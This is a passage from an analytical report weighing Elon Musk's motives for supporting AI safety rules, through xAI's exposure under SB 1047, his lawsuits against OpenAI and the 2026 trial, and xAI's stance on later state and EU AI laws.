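This result does not depend much on the assumptions. Grok 3 would fall below the compute threshold only if Epoch's figure were at least three and a half times too high. At 246 million chip-hours, it would fall below the cost threshold only if the price of an H100 were less than about 41 cents an hour.

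Musk could also have foreseen this when he posted. xAI had just opened a computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, whose obvious use was to train models large enough for the bill to cover. He had said in July that it contained 100,000 H100s. At 40% of top speed, they would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days and reach Grok 3's total in about 102 days. Even if only a quarter of the chips were working, xAI could have passed the threshold in just under four months.

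If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. xAI had almost certainly started training Grok 3 by then, so the duties that applied before training would not have covered that model. But before releasing it in February, xAI would have had to assess it for critical harms and add safeguards, and within 30 days of the release it would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance. All the duties would have applied to the next model of that size.

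The threshold may even have covered xAI more reliably than OpenAI. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold. OpenAI would probably still have been subject to the law because of other models, such as the very large GPT-4.5. Musk couldn't have known in August 2024 how efficiently OpenAI would train GPT-5. But SB 1047 was a poor choice if he wanted a law that would burden his rivals and spare xAI.

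### What compliance would have cost

The bill's paperwork and testing would have been cheap for a company of xAI's size. If xAI had hired 30 specialists at $500,000 a year each to write the protocol, run the tests and handle reports, and had spent another $5 million a year on auditors, outside testers and lawyers, the total would have been $20 million a year.

xAI had raised $6 billion in its May funding round alone, so $20 million was a third of one per cent of that. It was about 4% of the market cost of training Grok 3, and would have rented 100,000 H100s for roughly four days. If the true figure were five times higher, it would still be less than 2% of the funding round. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic, which had less to gain from playing down the burden than a company trying to look generous, also said that it could feasibly comply.

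A delay could have hurt xAI more than the paperwork. A month of extra testing before a release would have set it back a little over a point relative to the leaders on Epoch's index. If the tests had shown an unreasonable risk, the company could not have released the model until it fixed the problem. A developer with weak safety practices had more to fear from this prohibition than one that already tested thoroughly.

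The penalties were also larger than the compliance costs. At the market price above, a first violation involving Grok 3 could have cost up to $49 million and a repeat up to $147 million, in addition to any damages. Musk could not easily have avoided these penalties by moving assets between his companies, because the bill required courts to disregard corporate boundaries that affiliated companies had unreasonably set up to avoid liability. But xAI could have faced the penalties only if it had broken the law and somebody had suffered harm or been in imminent danger.

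So the bill would have placed some burden on Musk, but not a large one. His willingness to accept it for xAI shows that he didn't oppose all regulation of his own company, but not that he would have given up much money, or any of xAI's competitive position, to make AI safer.

### Dan Hendrycks's two roles

Dan Hendrycks, one of the bill's main advocates, was also Musk's safety adviser at xAI. He runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047 with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it or campaign for it.

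The bill's contents don't support the idea that xAI used this connection to help write a law that suited it. The bill's duties were the same for every developer of a covered model, and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matched one in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. If Hendrycks had wanted to protect xAI, he could have pushed for a threshold that Grok 3 would not cross within months.

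It is more plausible that Hendrycks influenced Musk. Astral Codex Ten's author, who had spoken to people who campaigned for the bill, imagines that Hendrycks "gets a lot of the credit" for Musk's decision to weigh in. If this guess is right, it could explain the timing without OpenAI's letter, since a campaign most needs a famous supporter in the days before a close contest.

Even if Hendrycks influenced the endorsement as an adviser, Musk's concern could still have been sincere. Musk had chosen an adviser who wanted binding rules on AI, and a developer that cared only about winning would have had little reason to do that, except perhaps to look responsible. The bill would also have strengthened Hendrycks's position at xAI, because its whistleblower protections covered contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed critical risks.

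Hendrycks made a larger sacrifice than Musk, who spent a few minutes writing posts. After opponents accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, he gave up about $20 million worth of shares in an AI company, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is evidence that his support was sincere.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also lists 48 Assembly votes in favour, but Wiener's office announced a 49–15 result in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

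A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly, so SB 1047 had seven to spare. Musk may have reassured a few members of the Democratic-controlled chamber, but he would have had to change at least eight votes to decide the outcome. The Senate had backed the bill overwhelmingly in May, but nine senators voted against it in August, which suggests that the industry campaign had more effect than he did.

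The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and the same day at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked him to sign it. Current employees of OpenAI and Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, which was riskier than Musk's endorsement. The decision was easier for xAI employees because Musk already supported the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that AI needed safety rules, and a year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53.

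His objection to size as a measure of danger looks better in hindsight than it did at the time. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months later and roughly matched Grok 3 on a hundredth of the compute. At the prices used above, training it would have cost around $5 million. From 2027, the state agency could have lowered SB 1047's compute threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold would have remained, so the agency would still have had no power over a model that cost so little.

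That is an argument for covering more models, but Newsom did not propose a stricter bill. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten points out that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would spare small developers, and its supporters had gladly given them. Its author suspects that Newsom was really returning favours to wealthy allies, including the technology investor Ron Conway, who had lobbied against the bill. The author was angry about the veto and relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, so this motive is possible but not established.

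### How much the endorsement reveals

Rivalry explains the endorsement less well than it explains the pause letter. SB 1047 would not have frozen OpenAI at its existing level while xAI caught up, and it would have covered xAI's own next model within a few months. Musk also did not name a rival or ask for an exemption.

Some of the provisions would still have been harder on Musk's competitors. OpenAI was losing safety staff that summer, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune that nearly half of its AI governance staff had decided to leave. Kokotajlo had given up his shares to avoid signing a nondisclosure agreement. The bill would have barred developers from using employment terms to keep workers from reporting safety violations to the state. xAI was younger and had fewer disaffected former employees, so it could expect fewer complaints.

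The bill posed a different problem for Meta, which publishes its Llama models for anyone to download and alter, because it required developers to test how people might modify a model after its release. A company that kept its models on its own servers could control this risk more easily. These advantages were modest, and Musk would have had to study the bill closely to notice them.

Musk's quarrel with OpenAI is a stronger alternative explanation. He was suing the company, which he accused of abandoning its founding purpose, and it had publicly opposed the safety bill five days earlier. By supporting the bill, he could present himself as the more responsible developer while giving up almost nothing. His remark that the bill affected xAI too would have helped with this, so it is evidence that he understood the bill but not that he acted without a grudge. However, Google and Meta also opposed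 the bill, and he had been asking governments to regulate AI since long before his dispute with OpenAI. He would probably have been inclined to support a bill like this even if OpenAI had stayed silent, though perhaps not publicly or that week.

Posting took little effort and risk, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Musk did take some risk, because on 26 August nobody knew that Newsom would veto the bill, and he was publicly disagreeing with one of xAI's investors. But a developer trailing its competitors could have accepted the same risk to gain a reputation for caution. A more committed supporter might have had xAI write to the governor during the month Newsom spent deciding. Astral Codex Ten's account of the campaign mentions no such effort.

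The endorsement is nevertheless better evidence of Musk's sincerity than the pause letter. He supported enforceable duties that would soon have applied to xAI, and said publicly that they would, while most of his competitors were trying to stop them. After the veto, he could have proved that he meant it by having xAI voluntarily adopt the bill's main precautions. Writing the protocol, testing Grok 3 against it and paying an outside auditor would together have cost about as much as four days of computing.

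## Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Musk endorsed SB 1047 three weeks after he sued OpenAI in federal court. That was his second lawsuit against the company, and xAI brought two more in 2025. No court had to decide why Musk wanted limits on AI, but he and his former partners testified under oath at the trial, and the lawsuits show how differently he treated OpenAI from his other rivals.

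| Case | Main complaint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI, California state court, February 2024 | OpenAI broke its founding agreement by keeping GPT-4 secret and serving Microsoft | Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 |
| Musk v. OpenAI, federal court in California, August 2024 | OpenAI's leaders enriched themselves at a charity's expense | The judge dismissed the main claims as too late on 18 May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal |
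| X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI, federal court in Texas, August 2025 | Apple shut out other chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone | Musk's companies dropped Apple from the case in September 2026 but kept suing OpenAI |
| xAI v. OpenAI, federal court in California, September 2025 | OpenAI obtained xAI's trade secrets by hiring its staff | The judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026, and xAI appealed in July |

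### The first suits and the takeover bid

Musk filed the first suit in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. He asked the court to make OpenAI open its research to the public, but did not ask for OpenAI to slow down. Publication would have shown every developer trailing OpenAI, including xAI, how OpenAI built its models. The request was odd for someone who feared what powerful AI could do in the wrong hands and who had accepted in 2016 that OpenAI should share less as its research advanced. He withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a judge was due to consider OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

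He sued again on 5 August, this time in federal court. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant, and xAI joined him as a plaintiff. Musk and xAI claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law by discouraging investors from funding OpenAI's competitors. Musk also asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to halt OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company while the case continued. She refused but offered an early trial, according to Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025).

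Halting the conversion could have been very expensive for OpenAI. KSL's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk, claims harassment* reported that the company had to finish it by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round. Losing a tenth of that money would have cost OpenAI 200 times the $20 million a year that SB 1047 might have cost a large developer. If Musk mainly wanted to slow OpenAI down, the lawsuit was a much better tool than the bill.

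In February 2025, Musk and other investors offered to buy OpenAI's operating assets for $97.4 billion in cash. The bidders set a deadline of 10 May and asked for access to the company's facilities, equipment and records (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*). Altman rejected the offer on social media the day it was made. Musk's lawyers then told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI's board stopped the conversion and preserved the charity's mission.

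All three explanations of Musk's motives can account for the bid. If it had succeeded, he would have gained the control his partners refused him in 2017, and xAI would have lost its best-known competitor. He could also have made OpenAI more cautious, if he wanted to. Even a failed bid could cause OpenAI trouble, because its nonprofit was supposed to get a fair price for whatever it gave up in the conversion, and regulators could now point to a public offer. A higher price would have benefited the charity, which was Musk's stated aim, and cost the business more, which OpenAI suspected was his real one.

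In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" and accused Musk of harassing it with lawsuits and press attacks. On X, it called these actions "bad-faith tactics to slow down OpenAI". The accusation by itself is weak evidence of Musk's motives, since OpenAI would have had good reason to make it whatever they were.

### A trial without the dangers of AI

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, "stole a charity". William Savitt, for OpenAI, replied that they were all there because Musk "didn't get his way", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

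Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit conversion OpenAI had completed in late 2025, remove Altman from the board, and return about $150 billion to the nonprofit, more than a sixth of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said such a ruling would have been "catastrophic" for the company (Ostrovsky, 2026, *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*).

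On his first day of testimony, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that two days later, Musk's lawyers pressed to discuss the risk of catastrophe. Judge Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that their client was building a company "in the exact same space" despite those risks. She said the trial was not about AI safety and told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. When Musk testified later that morning that the worst outcome was AI killing everyone, she warned him not to make such statements again.

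She also limited questions about xAI. Musk had contrasted the motives of nonprofit and for-profit developers, so she let Savitt ask in general terms whether the profit motive affected xAI's safety. She did not allow details about particular products, according to Lopatto and Robertson. The jury therefore heard nothing detailed about Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which might have undermined Musk's image as a defender of safety. Musk had planned to call Stuart Russell, who had advised FLI on the pause letter, but the ruling barred expert witnesses from discussing the risk of extinction. These limits made sense in a dispute about a charity, but they also made the trial a poor test of whether Musk's fear of AI was sincere.

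### What Musk said under oath

Musk testified that xAI was one of several companies working towards AGI and would probably not be the first to build it. If he believed that, he had a commercial reason to want the others slowed down, in addition to any fear of what they might build. But he also had a legal reason to play down xAI's prospects, because OpenAI's defence was that he had sued to help xAI. He also said that Tesla was not working on AGI, and Savitt then showed the jury a 2026 post in which Musk predicted that Tesla would be one of the companies to make it. A few months after the trial, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would outperform every current model.

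Savitt then questioned how much Musk cared about AI safety. He asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation on Twitter or X, and Musk said he didn't know off the top of his head. Musk had posted twice in support of SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, while this lawsuit was pending.

The lapse suggests that the endorsement was not very important to him, or at least not memorable. It is also slight evidence against the theory that he endorsed the bill to look better than OpenAI in court, since he missed an obvious chance to use it that way. Both inferences are weak, however, because Musk posts constantly and was an argumentative witness with an unreliable memory. In 2023 he had posted that he gave OpenAI about $100 million. When Savitt confronted him with the real figure of $38 million, he said he had been "mistaken".

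KTVU's *Live updates* records Musk agreeing that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and that xAI has the same problem. That was consistent with his support for rules that would apply to everyone. But when Savitt asked if he knew what a "safety card" was, apparently meaning the report that developers publish on a new model's risks and tests, Musk answered, "Why a card?" He seemed unfamiliar with the industry's usual format for safety reports, though he had backed a bill that would have made xAI test its models and publish its safety plans. When Savitt asked if he had ever looked at OpenAI's safety documents, Musk said he didn't think they had credibility.

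Musk also appeared to concede that xAI "partly" trains its models on the output of OpenAI's models, and suggested that all AI companies train on one another's output. Ostrovsky found no indication that other leading Western developers did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said it would be "pretty surprising" if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind were doing so.

If xAI was learning from OpenAI's models, a pause at the leader's level would have helped it more than a count of months suggests, because it could have kept training on the answers of models that OpenAI was still selling. But a follower that learns from the leader eventually needs the leader to keep improving. The testimony also makes xAI's complaint about stolen trade secrets look selective, although copying a chatbot's answers is different from taking confidential source code.

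### "The most important thing was catching up"

Two OpenAI witnesses described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained why he was leaving. Josh Achiam, then a researcher and now OpenAI's chief futurist, understood Musk to be saying that he would build AGI very fast, because he worried that someone else would get it first and misuse it. Achiam thought this was reckless and told him so in front of the whole company. Musk called him a "jackass". Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, later presented Achiam with a golden donkey trophy from some colleagues.

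Brockman's account of the meeting is harsher. He recalled Musk saying that he would not work on safety because the most important thing was catching up, and that there was no point in "the sheep" caring about safety if "the wolves" did not.

Like Schelling's hockey players, Musk could hold that view and still want a rule for everyone, as he had told the state governors seven months earlier. But the testimony undermines the idea that he would be especially careful without one.

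Both witnesses had a financial interest in OpenAI. Achiam's stake was worth more than $50 million, and Musk's lawyer suggested that Brockman's could exceed $30 billion if the company went public. Both were also recalling remarks from eight years earlier. Still, their accounts fit Musk's emails about losing to Google, which date from the same weeks as the remarks.

Altman testified that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI, including by launching a competitor and trying to poach its staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He attributed Musk's attacks on the company's deal with Microsoft to "jealousy, as we got more successful". As in its counterclaims, OpenAI did not need to establish whether Musk was motivated by ambition or revenge, since either would have damaged his case.

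### The verdict and the appeals

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed his claims. According to The American Bazaar, she said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" because there was so much evidence for the finding.

The law gave Musk two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. OpenAI therefore had to show that the harm he complained of had happened before certain dates:

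| Claim | Date of filing | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Microsoft's aiding and abetting | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not rule on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, and they were not asked to consider why Musk backed the pause letter or SB 1047.

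It does bear indirectly on why he sued. If he already had grounds for a suit by the summer of 2021, something else must explain why he waited until 2024. OpenAI's explanation was that in the meantime ChatGPT had succeeded and Musk had founded a competitor. Musk testified that he had no objection to Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, and that OpenAI's leaders "looted" the nonprofit only with the much larger Microsoft deal of 2023. He said that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from seeing them do it. The jury evidently thought he should have acted sooner, but it could have concluded that without believing OpenAI's account of his motives.

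Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She had suggested in court that an appeal would be difficult. The verdict did not resolve the antitrust claims, which she had set aside for a possible second phase. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) thought that three weeks of testimony about how fiercely AI companies compete would not make those claims any easier to prove.

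xAI lost its trade-secret case four weeks later. It had accused OpenAI of using new recruits, chiefly an engineer called Xuechen Li, to obtain confidential information that included Grok's source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 and let xAI try again, then dismissed the new version on 15 June. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets or that Li had revealed any while OpenAI was recruiting him. She said it would be "futile" for xAI to continue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

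xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would take this case to the Ninth Circuit too. Within hours OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, arguing that the suit "should never have been filed", as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports.

### Musk's defence of the charity

Musk says he sued to protect a charity. When Savitt asked why he had not founded another nonprofit in the eight years since leaving OpenAI, Musk replied that he thought he had already started one, "but they stole it". After the verdict, he said that letting it stand would set a precedent for looting charities.

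Some of his conduct supports this. He had turned down shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm, and in 2020, well before he had an AI company, he complained about Microsoft's influence. During the trial his lawyers told Judge Gonzalez Rogers that he would give any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, but she told them either to proceed on the basis that Musk would receive the money or to drop the case. She later rebuked Molo for telling the jury that they were "not asking for money".

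Giving away the damages would have shown that Musk was not suing to enrich himself directly, but it would not have ruled out a wish to harm a competitor, because OpenAI's business could have lost about $150 billion whoever received the money.

Musk was also rather inattentive to OpenAI's plans. Altman sent him the terms of the planned for-profit arm in 2018, and Musk admitted that he had not read the whole document, which was about four pages long. He also did not hold his own company to the standard he demanded of OpenAI. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why he had launched xAI as a for-profit company if he believed AGI belonged in an open-source nonprofit. xAI had also dropped its public-benefit status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI in his first suit of abandoning its public purpose.

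Musk's view that a for-profit arm must not outgrow its nonprofit is coherent, and it would explain why he objected to OpenAI's structure but not to that of xAI, which never took donations. That view is harder to reconcile with the majority stake he sought in 2017. Even if he sincerely wanted to protect the charity, that has little to do with slowing AI down, because a well-funded nonprofit could develop AI as fast as any company.

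### The quarrel as an explanation

The lawsuits fit a personal quarrel well. All four were against OpenAI, and none was against Google or Anthropic. Microsoft and Apple became defendants because of their deals with OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reports that when X and SpaceXAI settled with Apple on 14 September 2026, they said they would continue to pursue OpenAI. They permanently gave up their claims against Apple, and neither side disclosed the terms. OpenAI asked to see the terms, but the court refused because they were not relevant to the remaining claims, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports.

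Musk had called Anthropic "woke" and "evil". But on 6 May 2026, in the middle of his trial against OpenAI, xAI announced that Anthropic would take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, its first big data centre in Memphis. Musk wrote that the people he met at Anthropic had impressed him and that "no one set off my evil detector".

Musk's hostility to OpenAI also did not depend on which company had the best model, as it would have if he had only wanted to hold back the leader. Anthropic led Epoch AI's index when he filed the federal suit in August 2024, and OpenAI led it a year later, when his companies filed in Texas. By July 2026 Anthropic was ahead again, as Musk himself said, but xAI took its trade-secret case against OpenAI to the appeals court that month.

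Some of this has a commercial explanation. ChatGPT was Grok's most obvious rival for ordinary users, regardless of benchmark results, and the Texas suit was about access to iPhone users. Ostrovsky reports that fewer than 1% of Grok's users paid for it, compared with about 6% of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, meanwhile, was about to become one of SpaceX's largest customers, paying more than a billion dollars a month, which gave Musk a reason to think better of it. There is also a legal explanation, since Musk could bring a claim over the misuse of his donations only against the organisation that had received them.

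Even if Musk's quarrel with OpenAI explains his lawsuits, it does not necessarily explain his support for safety rules. In court he sought openness, money, control of the board and a different corporate structure, and he never asked a judge to limit what OpenAI could train. SB 1047 would have bound xAI too, so the quarrel explains the timing of his endorsement better than his decision to endorse the bill.

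If Musk supported limits mainly to restrain or contradict OpenAI, he should have lost interest in them later in 2026, once Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, and even more so if OpenAI began asking for limits too.

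## xAI's response to actual safety rules, 2025 to mid-2026

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Musk soon had more chances to support rules for frontier developers. Between May 2025 and June 2026, Congress considered blocking state AI laws, California and New York adopted similar but weaker laws than SB 1047, the European Union published a code of practice, and Illinois legislators passed a bill that revived outside audits. xAI almost caught up with the leading developer in July 2025 and then fell behind again. By then its models were large enough for these rules to cover them.

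Musk worked in the Trump administration from January to the end of May 2025, leading its effort to cut government spending. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, whose compute threshold SB 1047 had matched, on his first day in office. This left the states as the main source of binding AI safety rules in the United States.

### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, including any like SB 1047, for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May, while Musk was still in the administration. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause on 1 July.

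Musk fiercely attacked the spending bill in June over the national debt and the bill's treatment of newer industries, not over AI. He had already fallen out with Trump by then, so he would have risked little by also objecting to the moratorium.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists nine AI companies' positions on this question and several later laws. Some companies acted through trade associations, which can oppose a bill without every member agreeing.

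| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | Supported | Preferred federal rules | Supported | No public stance |
| SB 53, California | Endorsed | No public stance | Opposed through a trade group | No public stance | No public stance |
| RAISE Act, New York | None listed | None listed | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | No public stance |
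| SB 315, Illinois | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | No public stance |
| European code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed one chapter of three |

The index mainly tracks companies, so it doesn't rule out that Musk commented on these measures himself. But it counts his post about SB 1047 as xAI's position on that bill, so it would probably also have included a prominent endorsement of a later law.

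### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 was Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

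The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 does not require an outside audit or the ability to shut a model down, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas a first violation involving Grok 3 could have cost xAI about $49 million under SB 1047.

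Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI took no public position on the bill, but urged Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international rules as having met California's. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee listed the trade group TechNet among those that opposed the bill unless it was amended, but cautioned that some groups had not yet had time to react to recent changes.

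SB 53 covered xAI from the start. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the law's compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Other major developers were likely to cross it soon. For a while, then, the law applied more clearly to xAI than to some of its rivals. This gave xAI a commercial reason to oppose the law, but it did not do so publicly.

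New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. It still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have.

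SB 315 in Illinois brings back another part of SB 1047. From 2028, large developers would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks, and publish a redacted report. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed this bill in 2026. Musk and OpenAI had thus partly swapped positions, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also co-founded a political group with Andreessen Horowitz that campaigned against "burdensome regulation".

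xAI's silence on these laws is weak evidence, because companies ignore most bills. SB 53 also needed Musk's help less than SB 1047 had, since it was milder and drew on the advice of an expert group that Newsom himself had appointed. The original RAISE Act is a better test. It contained the strongest provision of a bill Musk had called on California to pass, and it faced organised opposition from the industry. Supporting it would have taken another post on X.

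The theory that Musk wanted to slow his competitors only partly fits this period. When SB 53 moved through the California legislature in the summer of 2025, xAI had nearly caught up, and Musk lost interest, as the theory predicts. But xAI was well behind again by December, and about nine months behind the leader in June 2026, without any renewed support for state laws. However, these laws would have done little to help xAI catch up, because none of them would have stopped the leaders while xAI kept training.

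Musk's quarrel with OpenAI fits his record slightly better. He supported a safety bill when OpenAI was fighting it and was silent when OpenAI stayed neutral or approved. But three state laws are too few to establish a pattern, and his move into Republican politics could also explain the change, since by mid-2025 much of the party saw state AI laws as a threat to American companies.

### The European code of practice

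xAI did take a position in Europe. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter concerns only the few that make the most advanced ones.

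xAI signed the safety chapter and rejected the other two. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Signing was voluntary. A developer that declined a chapter still had to obey the AI Act, but had to prove in some other way that it was doing so.

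The chapter xAI accepted is the one most like SB 1047. Developers who sign it commit to testing models for severe risks using current methods, giving qualified outside evaluators access in most cases, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Meta refused to sign any of the code. xAI's decision to accept only that chapter is the best evidence from 2025 that it still distinguished catastrophic risk from other reasons for regulation, as Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 had implied.

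Signing the chapter added little burden for xAI, because the AI Act already imposed safety duties on it and signing made it easier to show compliance. The parts xAI refused would have required it to document its models and adopt a copyright policy, which could help authors and publishers challenge how it had obtained their work. A company concerned mainly with its legal exposure could have made the same choice.

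### The suit over training data

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. The president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order depended on lawsuits, financial pressure and a future act of Congress. The Future of Life Institute lists no public stance from xAI on federal preemption, but the company soon challenged two state laws itself.

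xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, which Newsom had signed in September 2024. The law requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a summary of the data used to build it. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must address at least twelve topics, including whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information.

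Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint, which describes the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains the company's three constitutional claims. xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, the Fifth by taking its trade secrets through forced disclosure without compensation, and the Fourteenth's guarantee of due process by being too vague to follow.

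Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Brittain (2026) reported that Bernal found xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI did establish its right to sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge considered xAI's property claim too abstract. The company needed to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret.

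xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The case was still there on 22 July 2026, when the free-speech organisation described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) filed a brief arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

California's AB 2013 and SB 53 both took effect on 1 January 2026. One day after suing over AB 2013, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework and stated that it complied with SB 53. It fought the law on training data but accepted the one on catastrophic risk, much as it had done with the European code five months earlier.

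The suit is harder to reconcile with Musk's litigation against OpenAI. In 2024 he asked a court to make OpenAI open its research to the public. The following year xAI argued that even a summary of its training data was too valuable to disclose. Musk could answer that OpenAI had promised openness to its donors and xAI had not. That is a reasonable legal distinction, but it doesn't resolve the conflict if his concern was that secrecy in AI is dangerous.

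### The suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI act before it took effect on 30 June. The act would require developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money.

JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* counts six constitutional claims in xAI's complaint. xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was in effect forcing it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's opinions. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also argued that Colorado was improperly regulating companies in other states, that key terms in the act were too vague, and that the act violated the Constitution's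 guarantee of equal protection.

The Justice Department then moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the act would make companies guard against unintended differences in how their products affected racial groups and the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), Proskauer thought this was the first time the government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order.

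AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that by May a court had approved a pause in enforcement of Colorado's act. It also describes a compromise bill, SB 26-189, that removed the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027. If the compromise holds, xAI will have obtained much of what it wanted without a ruling on its constitutional arguments.

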